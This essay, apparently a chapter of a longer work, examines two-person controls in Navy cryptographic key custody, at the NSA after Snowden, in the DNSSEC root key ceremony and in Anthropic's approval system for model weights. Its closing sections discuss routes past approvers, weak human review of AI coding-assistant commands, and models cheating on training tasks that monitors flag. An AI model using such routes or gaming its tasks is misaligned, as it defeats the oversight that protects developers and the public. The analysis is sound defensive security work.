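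The two accounts disagree more about staffing than about what was possible. For 25 people, 160 messages a day is between six and seven each, which seems manageable if machines did the deciphering. But that is hard to call low output, and neither man's account is backed by records. The figure of a million messages is best treated as an unverified claim by a fairly well-placed witness.

Smith thought the Soviets could have read probably far more than a million messages. He doubted that most were useful in day-to-day operations, because many would have been months old when the Soviets deciphered them. He thought the worst damage was that the Soviet Navy learned where it was behind and what weapons and sensors the Americans would build next.

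Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger also concluded that the Soviets had made significant gains in naval warfare. The information covered weapons, sensors, tactics and the readiness of American forces, according to Off the Deck's *Spy Tale* (2010). An expert witness at Whitworth's trial went further and testified that the damage could shift the strategic balance. That prediction can't be checked because it was about a war that never happened.

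### Two people for every key

Two-person integrity (TPI) is meant to prevent anyone from being alone with a key. *Two-Person Integrity*, a page of Navy training material, gives three requirements:

- Two authorized people must be constantly present whenever anyone handles the material.
- Safes that store it must have two combination locks.
- Cipher equipment must have two locking devices and a physical barrier.

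Under two-person integrity, nobody may have both combinations or sole possession of a key. The rule also covers maintenance manuals for cipher machines, so it would protect diagrams like those Whitworth allegedly sold.

Accounting for keys also requires two people. At each shift change, the new supervisor and a witness count every item at the station. When an expired key is destroyed, two people must watch until it is completely destroyed before signing the record. They also check the residue and search the area for scraps. A custodian who has to destroy keys in front of an attentive witness has no chance to copy them in private at that stage.

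The second person watching someone handle cryptographic keys needs less expertise than the second person beside a nuclear weapon, because anyone can recognize a camera pointed at a key card.

Packaging protects keys before they reach the user. The NSA once shipped pieces of key tape in plastic bags, and Walker and Whitworth took them out, copied them and put them back, according to Tech Monitor. This prompted the NSA to develop protective packaging, including sealed canisters, which make it harder to copy next month's keys without leaving signs. The canisters don't protect a key once the user has properly removed it, and Walker usually copied keys after use.

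TPI takes a lot of staff time. A retired Navy cryptologist, commenting on Schneier's post, recalled that his command divided everyone into two groups. One group had the combination to a safe's outer door, and the other had the combination to a second safe inside it. Someone from each group had to be available at all times, which he called "a scheduling nightmare".

The Navy can also excuse a unit from some requirements. The Federation of American Scientists has a description of the Navy office that keeps the central record of keys, and the office's duties include approving waivers of physical security rules. A waiver may be the only practical choice on a small ship with few qualified people, but a custodian is also most likely to work alone in a small crew.

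### What changed after 1985

Two-person control of keys may be older than the Walker case. The NSA history reports that the case led to a decision in 1988 to "emphasize two-person control". The word "emphasize" suggests that some version already existed, but the passage does not describe one. The retired cryptologist remembered the requirement arriving after Walker's arrest. His account is firsthand, but he wrote it 20 years later and had handled intelligence traffic rather than fleet broadcasts.

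Keys for nuclear orders have long had their own rules. In March 1988 the Department of Defense left them out of its new procedures for top-secret keys because a Joint Chiefs of Staff publication already covered them. The Navy still separates these keys from ordinary ones. The U.S. Marine Corps' *EKMS-1E* (2017), a manual for ordinary keys, refers readers elsewhere for the "Two Person Control" material that authenticates nuclear orders.

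Two-person control most likely began with nuclear material and spread to many more of the fleet's ordinary keys because of the Walker case. Whitworth copied keys at one post after another for years, which fits this account. His copying would also have been possible if the Navy had a two-person rule on paper and ignored it, which is roughly Smith's view of the procedures in general.

### Testing the rule against the ring

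*John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) quotes Heath asking why the system was "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone". Two-person integrity would have addressed that weakness directly, but it depends on the second person being reliable and does not cover everything the ring stole.

| What the spies did | With an attentive partner | With a careless or corrupt partner |
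|---|---|---|
| Copied expired keys before destroying them | The partner sees the copying | The partner signs the record without watching |
| Took keys to a van to photograph them | The thief cannot open the safe or leave with a key alone | The partner opens the second lock and lets the key leave |
| Copied repair diagrams | The partner sees the copying | The partner looks away or helps |
| Stole classified messages and other documents | The rule does not apply | The rule does not apply |

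TPI would probably have stopped Walker's early routine, in which he copied keys for years without help. He would have had to recruit a partner or find an inattentive one, and every approach to a colleague would have risked a report to the authorities.

Whitworth would have been harder to stop at Alameda because he was in charge. His partner would often have been a subordinate, who might have hesitated to ask why the chief was taking keys outside, or might have signed a destruction record as a favor at the end of a long shift.

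Collusion was also a realistic danger. Walker recruited his friend, brother and son into the ring, so he could clearly persuade people who trusted him. If the Navy had assigned Walker and Whitworth to the same safe, they could have satisfied TPI together and had all the access they needed.

Even an imperfect partner would have limited the loss, because the Navy changed its keys daily. Suppose the partner stopped paying attention one day in ten, and the thief could tell when. The thief would get about 36 days of keys a year instead of 365, and the Soviets could not use those keys to read the other days' messages. Model weights lack this protection, because a single lapse long enough to copy the file gives the thief the whole model.

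### Electronic keys

The Walker case also increased the pressure to replace paper keys. The NSA promised to speed up the introduction of the KG-84, a cipher machine that could receive its keys electronically. Until electronic key management became practical in the 1990s, someone had to carry keys from the NSA's plant to every ship, aircraft and radio that used them, according to the Crypto Museum's *KOI18 Guide*. The keys were holes punched in a tape of laminated paper and plastic, and anyone who handled an unsealed tape could copy it.

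With electronic distribution, the sender can encrypt a new key with another key that the receiving device already holds, then send it over an ordinary radio link. A clerk who copies the encrypted key cannot use it without the other key, so in principle it needs far less two-person handling in transit than a readable key. The people who install the first key still need supervision, as does anyone who can extract a readable key from the device.

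A key that is electronic but not encrypted is still easy to steal. The 1988 supplement applied its rules for top-secret keys to locally generated keys that users stored for later, whether on paper or in electronic form, and exempted only those for immediate use. Instructions for the SPENDEX-40, a secure telephone, which the Crypto Museum has published, warn that its keys are most exposed to spies after leaving their canister and while they are in a KYK-13, a small device for loading keys. Two-person integrity is harder to apply to such a device, because the second person may not be able to tell an unauthorized copy from the normal loading of a key.

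## The NSA's two-person rule for system administrators after Snowden

System administrators, who keep computers and networks running, are much harder to watch than a colleague handling a key card. Someone watching the colleague only has to look out for a camera, but administrators copy files all day and may be in a different building from the files. Edward Snowden was a 29-year-old administrator in Hawaii, working as an NSA contractor, when he took a huge number of the agency's secret documents, some of which he gave to journalists in 2013. That June the agency's director promised a two-person rule, but three years later auditors found only part of it in place.

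### What an administrator can do

General Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, told a House Intelligence Committee hearing on June 18, 2013, that a system administrator helps run all or part of a network and also sets up its auditing (*Disclosure of National Security Agency Surveillance Programs*, 2013). Administrators may therefore be able to switch off or edit the logs that would expose a theft, whereas a technician who tampers with a warhead usually cannot change the record of who entered the vault.

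Administrators also work at a different pace. People who service a weapon follow a written procedure, and a qualified partner can check each step against it. An administrator may type hundreds of commands in a shift, and a single command can copy ten thousand files. That command could be a backup, a move to a new server or a theft, and a partner would have to know which files were supposed to move, and where, to tell the difference.

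Snowden was responsible for a SharePoint site, where staff share documents. This gave him greater access and let him move files freely, according to Defense Daily's *Gen. Alexander Vows New Security Measures In Wake Of Snowden Affair*. The government estimates that he took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, or about 5,000 a day. But Alexander said that the NSA's database of Americans' phone records required special certificates, and that he knew of no sign that Snowden could get into it.

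NSA analysts already had to write down their grounds for suspecting a phone number and get approval from one of 22 designated people before searching the phone-records database. Those people had approved fewer than 300 numbers, so each had time to read the requests. An administrator's partner would face far more decisions, most of them about routine, legitimate work.

### The promises of 2013

Alexander told the committee that the NSA was working on a two-person rule for administrators and a way to block people from taking information out. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reported that even routine administration would require two people with comparable authority and experience. Sampson's *This is how the NSA plans to stop the next PRISM leak* described a rule for copying data to portable devices, similar to one the military had adopted after the WikiLeaks disclosures.

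In July 2013, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter blamed the Snowden leak on two mistakes, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Defense Carter at the Aspen Security Forum* (2013). Agencies had put too much information in one place so that they could share it, and one person had the authority to both read and move it. Carter proposed separating information more strictly and adopting a system like the one for nuclear weapons, in which two people "rated in the same specialty" are always present. He gave the example of the red line that people must not cross near the aircraft at Barksdale, where the warheads from Minot had landed unnoticed in 2007.

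Carter's rule would have required two administrators to work simultaneously whenever they were inside a system holding highly classified material. Neither could download anything without the other's approval, according to The New York Times' *Military to Deploy Units Devoted to Cyber Operations*. Unlike a guard or a second person at the server room door, the rule would have covered an administrator working remotely.

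Press reports disagreed about how much of the two-person rule the NSA had already implemented. In CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA*, Alexander said the agency had implemented the rule and that its server rooms were now locked and open only to two-person teams. Extending the rule to the whole agency would take time because about 15,000 sites needed fixing and some small ones had only one administrator. Defense Daily, reporting on the same conference, listed two-person authentication for moving documents among the measures still under consideration.

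In August Alexander announced a different approach, a plan to eliminate 90 percent of system administrator positions in the coming years by moving to a cloud system that needed fewer people to store and transfer data, according to The Washington Times (2013). ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators in wake of Prism scandal* reported that this would cut the number of administrators from about 1,000 to 100. When Alexander gave Congress the figure of 1,000 in June, he said that the agency was still counting and that most of its administrators were contractors. The NSA had always planned to automate much of the work, and the leak sped this up, according to Silicon UK's *NSA To Lay Off 90 Percent Of Its System Administrators*.

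### What the auditors found

The NSA responded with 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives, which its director wanted finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress that it had completed 34. Congress ordered an independent check, and the Department of Defense Inspector General reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The Pentagon released a redacted version in June 2017, after a lawsuit described in The New York Times' *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says* (2017).

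The auditors picked seven initiatives they considered higher risk. Between January and July 2016 they visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas and Utah sites and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. The sites were not a statistical sample, so the findings may not hold for the whole agency.

| Initiative | Auditors' judgment |
|---|---|
| Create a new model of system administration, with tiers of access | Effective |
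| Count the administrators and remove unneeded access | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly done |
| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not effective |

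Staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing people to enter the data centers and machine rooms, but security inside was weaker. In Texas, Utah and North Carolina, the auditors saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment. The NSA had no guidance on managing keys, presumably rack keys, and did not sufficiently oversee the people and equipment inside. If two people enter such a room together and then split up, each can reach a server alone, which the nuclear two-person concept would not allow.

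Two-stage authentication requires administrators to prove their identity in at least two separate ways, so it hinders outsiders with a stolen password but not the administrators themselves. The NSA had started with its highest-risk administrators but had not covered all of them. Officials admitted that they had no formal process for deciding whom to include first.

None of the seven initiatives was the rule Carter had described, which required two administrators to work together inside a system. The NSA may have had a separate initiative for that rule, since most of the list of 40 is redacted. The published findings are about rooms and do not show whether a lone administrator could still copy files from a desk elsewhere.

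### The missing baseline

Privileged users, including administrators, are people whose access goes well beyond what normal work requires. Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many it had. Officials told the auditors that they had counted them in a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had. In the summer of 2013, the agency removed privileged access from some but not all of these users and made those who lost it reapply by email.

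The NSA recorded its reduction in privileged users as complete in July 2013, but the Department of Defense Inspector General reported that their number rose steadily once re-enrollment began. The agency had used its new count to report that it had already made the cuts, while the auditors thought it should have treated the count as a starting point for them.

Much the same happened with data transfer agents, the people authorized to move data on removable media. The NSA's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 the agency required anyone who wanted this authority to apply for it. Officials then compared the number of applications with their old estimate of the number of agents, which they acknowledged had no evidence behind it, and reported a reduction. They could have reported one even if the number of agents had not fallen, because the estimate might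 have been too high. The figures are redacted, but the number of approved agents kept growing over the following year.

The NSA's deputy chief information officer said the aim was to overhaul the approval process and vet every agent, not to reduce their number. Vetting is useful, but the initiative was officially a reduction in the number of agents. An AI company that wants fewer people to be able to copy its weights should use its permission system to count who can do so before removing anyone. Permissions that expire unless renewed would also help keep the number down.

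### Fewer administrators or paired ones

Suppose one administrator in 1,000 would steal data if given the opportunity. With 1,000 administrators, the agency has about a 63 percent chance of employing at least one such thief. If it cuts the number to 100, the chance falls to just under 10 percent.

Suppose the agency keeps all 1,000 administrators and has an existing colleague watch each one's work. If each thief tries once and the watcher misses one theft in ten, the chance of at least one successful theft is also just under 10 percent. Doing both would reduce it to about 1 percent. But if the agency hired another 1,000 administrators with the same access to make up the pairs, the chance would be about 18 percent.

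A second person is more useful against a thief who needs many sessions, as Snowden apparently did, because each session is another chance to notice the theft. Reducing the number of administrators doesn't depend on anyone paying attention, but it may leave each remaining administrator with access to more data. The people who maintain the automation that replaces administrators also need broad access, so they have to count as administrators too.

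Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, doubted that anyone could automate 90 percent of an administrator's job, or that doing so would improve security. He argued that computer systems need trusted people to run them and that an agency of the NSA's size would need thousands. His objection is weaker against a smaller cut, which could still remove people who never needed the access. The auditors confirmed that the NSA had removed some such people.

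Requiring administrators to work in pairs makes it harder to cut their number. Keeping one administrator on duty around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours a week, while keeping two on duty takes at least nine. A small site with one administrator would have to hire more, supervise the work remotely or ask for an exemption. The redactions make it impossible to tell how close the NSA came to its target of a 90 percent cut. A steady rise in privileged users is hard to reconcile with a cut that large, although other kinds of privileged user could account for some of the increase.

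### Why the work stalled

The NSA had cleared staff, a large budget and a recent disaster to learn from. The main cause the auditors documented was poor planning. The agency had no overall strategy for the initiatives and no agreed way to measure whether one was finished. Its deputy chief information officer consistently told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks and planning how to reduce them. It did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, almost three years after the leak. In some cases, officials wrote the internal report on an initiative after declaring it complete.

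Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, called the agency's progress "a good news story". He said that the NSA had acted tactically because the danger was urgent, that finishing everything by June 2015 had not been feasible and that no organization could eliminate insider risk. He added that it was hard to secure a vast network whose tasks changed daily while policy was pushing agencies to share more information. The auditors accepted that the NSA's situation was fluid, but said it should still have had a strategy. Smithberger agreed with all their recommendations, though his plan for expanding two-stage authentication still left out some administrators.

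Other causes are plausible, but the unredacted text does not establish them. Pairing may have been too expensive at small sites, a problem Alexander had described from the start. The push to share information may have created more work for people who move data, which would help explain why their number grew. Managers may also have wanted to report many finished initiatives to Congress. A shortage of money is a weaker explanation for the unlocked racks, since locking a rack costs little. Nor can a shortage of money explain why nobody kept a reliable list of privileged users.

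In July 2018, three years after the June 2015 deadline, the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency still had not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centers and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Alexander had said five years earlier that the server rooms were locked and open only to people in pairs. The inspector general also found that staff were not scanning removable media for viruses, according to The Daily Beast.

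## The internet root key ceremony, where a secret takes several people to use

The NSA struggled to pair up administrators who work on its systems all day. The custodians of the internet's root key use it only about four times a year, so it is practical to bring together more than a dozen people each time. The device that holds the key also enforces the rule that several people must take part, because it signs only after reading cards belonging to three different people.

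### What the key protects

When someone types a web address, the Domain Name System (DNS) finds the numerical address of the right machine. The original system had no strong way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one, so an attacker could send a bank's customers to a fake site. A set of extensions called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which are made with a private key and checked with the matching public key.

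The signatures form a chain. Those at the root, the top of the system, authenticate the keys of domains such as .com, whose signatures authenticate the keys of the names below them. Software that checks the chain needs only the root's public key in advance. Anyone who could use the matching private key without other people's help could sign a false set of root keys and then forge answers for any name. The forged answers would pass the check, though the attacker would still have to get them to the victim's computer.

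The root has two private keys, controlled by separate organizations. The company Verisign uses the zone-signing key whenever the root's data changes, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. The key-signing key (KSK) signs only the keys themselves, so it is needed much less often. It belongs to IANA, the body that manages the root. The nonprofit ICANN runs IANA through an affiliate.

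### A ceremony from door to signature

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to take part before anyone can use the key. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness, both staff members, must enter the safe room together. The administrator follows a script, and the witness records any departure from it. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* adds a second administrator and a second witness, who stay in the outer ceremony room so that two staff members are there too.

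The safe room has two safes, one for the equipment and one for the cards that activate it, and a different person opens each. In an early ICANN script, each of them shields the combination from the camera, then signs a log with the time and the reason for opening the safe.

The cards belong to seven crypto officers, volunteers from the internet community who have no affiliation with ICANN, IANA or Verisign. Each card stays in a deposit box inside the safe, so the officer cannot use it elsewhere. The officer keeps a physical key to the box. Opening the box also requires a key that the administrator holds, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), so staff cannot reach the card without the officer unless they drill the box.

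Inside the box, the card is in a tamper-evident bag with a serial number. The officer reads the number aloud, and it should match the one in the script. If someone had cut the bag open and put the card in a new one, the number would be different. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires a signed, sealed and numbered bag for any card or drive that a trusted person is not constantly watching.

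The root key is in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and does the calculations that use them. Three of the seven officers insert their cards one at a time, and at least three must stay while the module is active. An arrangement that lets any M of N authorized people act, but no fewer, is called a quorum. Unlike the Navy's two-person integrity, it does not depend on a partner paying attention. But the module verifies the cards rather than who holds them, so one person with three cards could activate it. The PIN would not prevent this, because IANA sets it to 11223344 for every card and publishes it.

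The signing computer has no network connection. Staff bring in Verisign's new public keys on removable media, after confirming the file's hash with Verisign through a separate channel such as a telephone call. The module signs the keys, and the signatures go back to Verisign. The private root key never leaves the module except as an encrypted backup.

IANA lets members of the public and reporters attend as witnesses, and it publishes nearly everything. After the ceremony of August 12, 2026, it posted the original and annotated scripts, footage from three cameras, the logs, and the signing computer's operating system with its hash (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026). Judging by the log file names, the four signing runs took place within about 16 minutes, two hours after the start. Most of the four-hour slot presumably went to reaching the key, checking the equipment, and destroying two old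 modules.

### The odds of a conspiracy

IANA chose these combinations of people so that the chance of a dishonest group being able to use the key is below one in a million, assuming that 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest. With seven officers, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 1 in 270. Two people can open each safe, so the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 9.75 percent. If there are also two administrators and two witnesses to choose from, the chance that every barrier fails is:

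0.0038 × 0.0975⁴ ≈ 1 in 3 million

With five administrators and five witnesses, it would rise to about 1 in 550,000, which is above IANA's limit. Adding people can therefore increase the risk, as Sagan warned about extra guards.

The calculation also assumes that one person's dishonesty is independent of another's, but the administrators, witnesses and safe controllers all work for the same organization. If someone could pressure or deceive all of them at once, only the officers would remain as a safeguard, and the odds would return to about 1 in 270. The officers are valuable mainly because they are outside volunteers who do not share an employer with the staff.

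### How to split a secret

IANA uses a second quorum to protect its backups of the root key. It encrypts the backups and splits the encryption key into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. A different group of volunteers keeps the shares in various parts of the world, and each volunteer must prove once a year that they still have their share.

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir worked out how to make a secret usable only when several people cooperate. A secret kept in one place is easy to lose, but each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal it. Shamir cites a puzzle in which 11 scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, every possible group of five needs a lock that none of them can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist carries 252 keys.

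Shamir replaced the locks with points on a curve. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Choose a line that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as:

y = 7 + 3x

Each person gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, so any two people can work back to its value at x = 0:

- With the first and second shares, the slope is (13 − 10) / (2 − 1) = 3, and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7.
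- With the first and third, the slope is (16 − 10) / (3 − 1) = 3, and the secret is again 10 − 3 = 7.
- With the second and third, the slope is (16 − 13) / (3 − 2) = 3, and the secret is 13 − (2 × 3) = 7.

One person cannot do this, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. A share can still reveal something about the secret. Someone who has (2, 13) and knows that the slope is a whole number can tell that the secret is odd, because it is 13 minus an even number.

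Real schemes prevent this with finite-field arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a prime, as hours do on a clock. If the prime is 17, the three shares stay the same, but an even secret such as 8 now also fits the point (2, 13), with a slope of 11, since 8 + (2 × 11) = 30 and 30 − 17 = 13. Every possible secret from 0 to 16 fits the share with exactly one slope, so if the slope was chosen at random, the share reveals nothing about the secret. Real schemes use a much larger prime, and a five-of-seven scheme uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

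When a holder leaves, the organization can choose a new curve with the same secret and hand out new shares, which do not combine with the old ones. But combining enough shares reconstructs the whole secret, and anyone who controls the machine that combines them can take it. IANA therefore restores its backup key inside a hardware security module.

### What strict custody costs

A lock that keeps out thieves can also fail and keep out its owner. On February 11, 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in El Segundo, California, found a fault that blocked access to one of the safes. IANA's head, Kim Davies, postponed the ceremony (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). Workers began the repair on Friday, February 14, and were still fitting a new lock on Saturday afternoon. Davies set a new starting time just over three days after the original one (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony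 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*). IANA reserves a standby day after each ceremony but had never needed one in ten years of ceremonies, according to the technical blog RIPE Labs (2020).

The delay did not interrupt service, because the new signatures were for a period that began seven weeks later. IANA also had a complete second facility in Culpeper, Virginia.

The pandemic was a more serious problem because the officers could not travel to either facility. Without another ceremony, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July 2020, according to Domain Incite (2020). In March, Davies suggested using three officers' cards without the officers present. They could either send in their keys or let staff drill open their boxes. Myasoedov (2020) replied on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the system of volunteers.

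IANA went ahead with a version of the plan. Four officers sent in their deposit-box keys, and staff stood in for them on April 23. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) had described this arrangement beforehand. The ceremony still used the required number of cards, but the quorum in the room no longer included outsiders. The public had to rely on the staff's honesty and the recording. This was probably better than letting the checks fail, but it shows that the quorum's independence depended on people being able to travel.

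IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records that the staff signed keys for three quarters instead of one. This gave IANA more time, but it also had to guard the signatures it had not yet released. IANA does not normally allow signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, because an attacker who stole them could misuse old keys for longer. It changed its policy 16 days before the ceremony so that it could make later signatures and hold them back until they came within the limit.

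IANA now has a standing procedure for such emergencies. If officers cannot attend, they send their keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. If there is no time for that, staff drill open the boxes on camera, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025). Once enough officers can attend, IANA holds an extra ceremony and gives them new keys.

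The pandemic also delayed the replacement of the root key. IANA plans to replace the key after five years, but the current one has been in use since 2018. According to a timeline from NOG.fi, a network operators' group, officers could not travel for the preparations in 2020 and 2021, and IANA later abandoned a key it had made in 2023 because the module was reaching the end of its life. The next key is due to replace the current one on October 11, 2026, according to ICANN.

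### Keys for weights, and the weights themselves

The ceremony works because the root key is small, people rarely need it, and no readable copy leaves the module. The weights of a model in use meet none of these conditions, though a key that encrypts the weights can meet some.

| Condition | Key that encrypts weights | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fits easily in a module | Yes | No, they can take up terabytes |
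| People rarely need it | Only for archived copies | No, the model runs all day |
| Never leaves the module in readable form | Possible for a master key | No, chips need plaintext weights |

An encryption key is typically 32 bytes long, however large the file it protects. A company could keep the key to an archived checkpoint in a module and require three of seven people to use it. Waiting a day for them would rarely matter. But a company that starts new servers throughout the day cannot gather three people each time, so software has to release the keys to the chips. A quorum could still control the master key and any change to the software's rules for releasing keys.

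A quorum that must approve every use of the weights' encryption key protects less than the root key's quorum does. The root key remains safe after each use because a signature does not help anyone make a different one. But once three people have approved decrypting the weights, anyone who can read the decrypted file can copy it without the key.

A company could split the weights instead of the key, but each of Shamir's shares would normally be as large as the original. Seven shares of a two-terabyte model would take up 14 terabytes. Encrypting the file and splitting its 32-byte key gives the same protection in storage and takes up far less space.

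If couriers lose the chain of custody while carrying copies of a new root key between facilities, IANA treats the key as compromised and never puts it into service, since it can easily make another. A company that lost track of a drive containing a finished model would have to discard months of training to follow the same rule, and whoever had the drive could still run the model.

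## Anthropic's two-party control over model weights

Anthropic uses two-party control, which lets an employee access model weights only after a second person approves the request. A ceremony like IANA's would be impractical because engineers may need a frontier model's weights on any working day. In describing the control, Anthropic does not say that the approver must be in the room or watch what the requester does next.

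### The 2023 proposal

Anthropic made an early public case for two-party control in its blog post *Frontier Model Security* (2023), calling it "necessary to secure advanced AI systems" and proposing it for every system that develops, trains, hosts or deploys frontier models. Nobody would have persistent access to critical systems, and an employee who needed access would have to ask a coworker for it, give a business reason and get it only for a limited time. According to Anthropic, major technology companies already worked this way to guard against highly capable attackers and their own insiders, and even small AI labs could do the same. Anthropic was still putting the control in place itself at the time.

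The post compared the rule to the most secure vaults, which two people open with two keys, and to multi-person reviews in manufacturing, food safety, medicine and financial technology. It did not mention nuclear weapons. Both keyholders must be present when a vault opens. Anthropic's control is closer to a review in a factory or accounts department, where the second person often signs a batch record or a payment and moves on. Anthropic's approver decides only whether the work may begin, whereas a technician's partner beside a nuclear weapon stays and watches it.

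### How a request works

Anthropic described the working system in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights goes through four steps:

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a justification.
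3. A second person authorizes the request at the time the employee makes it.
4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

The physical key stops an outsider who has only copied a password. An outsider with malware on an employee's laptop might get past it by waiting for the employee to log in and then sending a request from the open session. The approver is then the main obstacle. An approver who knows the supposed requester is on holiday would become suspicious, and one who telephones to check would expose the fraud. IANA takes a similar precaution when it confirms Verisign's files by a separate channel.

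Because the second person must approve each request when it arrives, employees cannot collect permissions in advance. Automatic expiry keeps old permissions from piling up, as they did at the NSA. Expiry does much less against a thief who already has access. Even one hour would be enough to copy the weights over a fast link unless another control, such as an outbound bandwidth limit, slowed the transfer.

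Anthropic claimed fairly modest benefits for the system, saying that the theft of any one account is less likely to expose the weights and that the security team has less access to monitor.

### Whom the control can stop

In October 2024, Anthropic's security policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 should protect against, but excluded state programs that compromise insiders (Anthropic, 2024). In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, the company narrowed this to "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights and cannot request it. All other insiders count as sophisticated, and ASL-3 does not cover them.

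The definition of a "sophisticated insider" depends entirely on access, though the word "sophisticated" suggests a trained spy. Anyone entitled to use the two-party system can request access to weights, so every legitimate user is a sophisticated insider. The nuclear two-person concept has the opposite emphasis.

Anthropic's exclusion has a practical reason. Suppose an engineer has to find out why a checkpoint will not load. The engineer says so in the request, and the approver, who knows about the fault, rightly agrees. The engineer then fixes the fault and copies the file in the same session. Because the justification was true, even a careful approver had no reason to refuse. The system does record who had access, when and why, which would give investigators a short list of suspects if they ever learned of the theft.

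| Attacker | Effect of two-party control |
|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen password but no security key | The login fails |
| Outsider controlling an employee's open session | The approver may notice an unexpected request |
| Employee who cannot request access | The system grants nothing |
| Employee with a genuine reason for access | The approver will probably agree, but a record remains |
| Two employees working together | One approves the other's request |
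| Someone controlling an automated job that reads weights | No request reaches an approver |
| Cloud technician with physical access to the machine | No request reaches an approver |

The last case was at the center of the online argument over Anthropic's policy. An Anthropic employee said he counted cloud staff with physical access but no permission to use weights among the attackers the company protects against, and his impression was that the protection was strong. If he is right, something other than two-party control must provide that protection, because a technician can open a server without requesting access. Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, protection against insiders and approval of access for model deployments. Those rules restrict what the partner's staff may do through software, but they do not make the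 hardware resistant to someone with physical access.

When Anthropic announced the protections in May 2025, it promised to keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. Fifteen months later, it still excluded such insiders from the protections' scope. Its risk reports from February, April and August 2026 all list two-party control. By February, Anthropic had extended its description of the control to cover "other sensitive resources" as well as weights, and it redacted part of that entry. In the August report, according to rud.is, the company redacted caveats on six of its ten main controls without saying which six. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how many exceptions the two-party rule has.

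In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on October 19, 2026, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they were in February, but it does not guarantee how well they will work against future attackers. By January 2027, it also wants central records of all its critical development work, which it would use AI to search for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". These records could protect against misuse by an authorized employee better than an approval rule, because they would cover what people do after they get access.

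### The approver's workload

Suppose a company's staff make 200 requests for access each day and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all takes nearly 17 hours of staff time. If approvers glance at each request for 30 seconds instead, they save 15 hours a day, but nobody notices the weaker review until a bad request arrives.

Shorter access periods give approvers more requests to review. If 25 people work with weights throughout an eight-hour day, they make 25 requests when access lasts all day and 200 when it expires every hour. Hourly expiry limits each session more tightly, but it leaves approvers an eighth of the time for each decision.

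Bad requests are also so rare that approvers get no practice at spotting them. If the company receives about 50,000 requests a year and one in 100,000 is malicious, it will receive a malicious one about every two years. If 20 approvers share the work equally, each will see one about every 40 years. Refusing a legitimate request annoys a colleague immediately.

Anthropic has found this effect in a related kind of review. Its coding tool, Claude Code, normally asks the user before running a command that is not on their allowlist. In its February report, Anthropic judged that this review "appears to be weak against even simple attempts" to make a harmful command look relevant to the user's task. It thought this was probably because reviews almost never turn up anything malicious, so users have little reason to be careful. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands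 automatically.

The finding may not fully apply to requests for model weights. An employee supervising a coding assistant checks a stream of small steps in their own work. A colleague's request for weights is more serious and probably gets more attention, at least while such requests are rare. If a reviewer received 200 a day, the requests would feel much more like the assistant's commands.

Reviewers can also dismiss a warning. Anthropic trains its models on simulated tasks and uses automated monitors to flag tasks that a model could pass by cheating. A person then decides what to do about each flagged task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 flawed tasks were arriving faster than the company could filter or fix them. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should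 have. Someone approving access to weights usually has less information, because no monitor has marked the request as suspicious.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic gave no figures for how many requests its staff make, how many they refuse or how long they spend on each. A refusal rate would mean little if nearly all requests are legitimate. Planting bad requests would be a better test, much as the unannounced test at Minot revealed more than the scheduled inspections.

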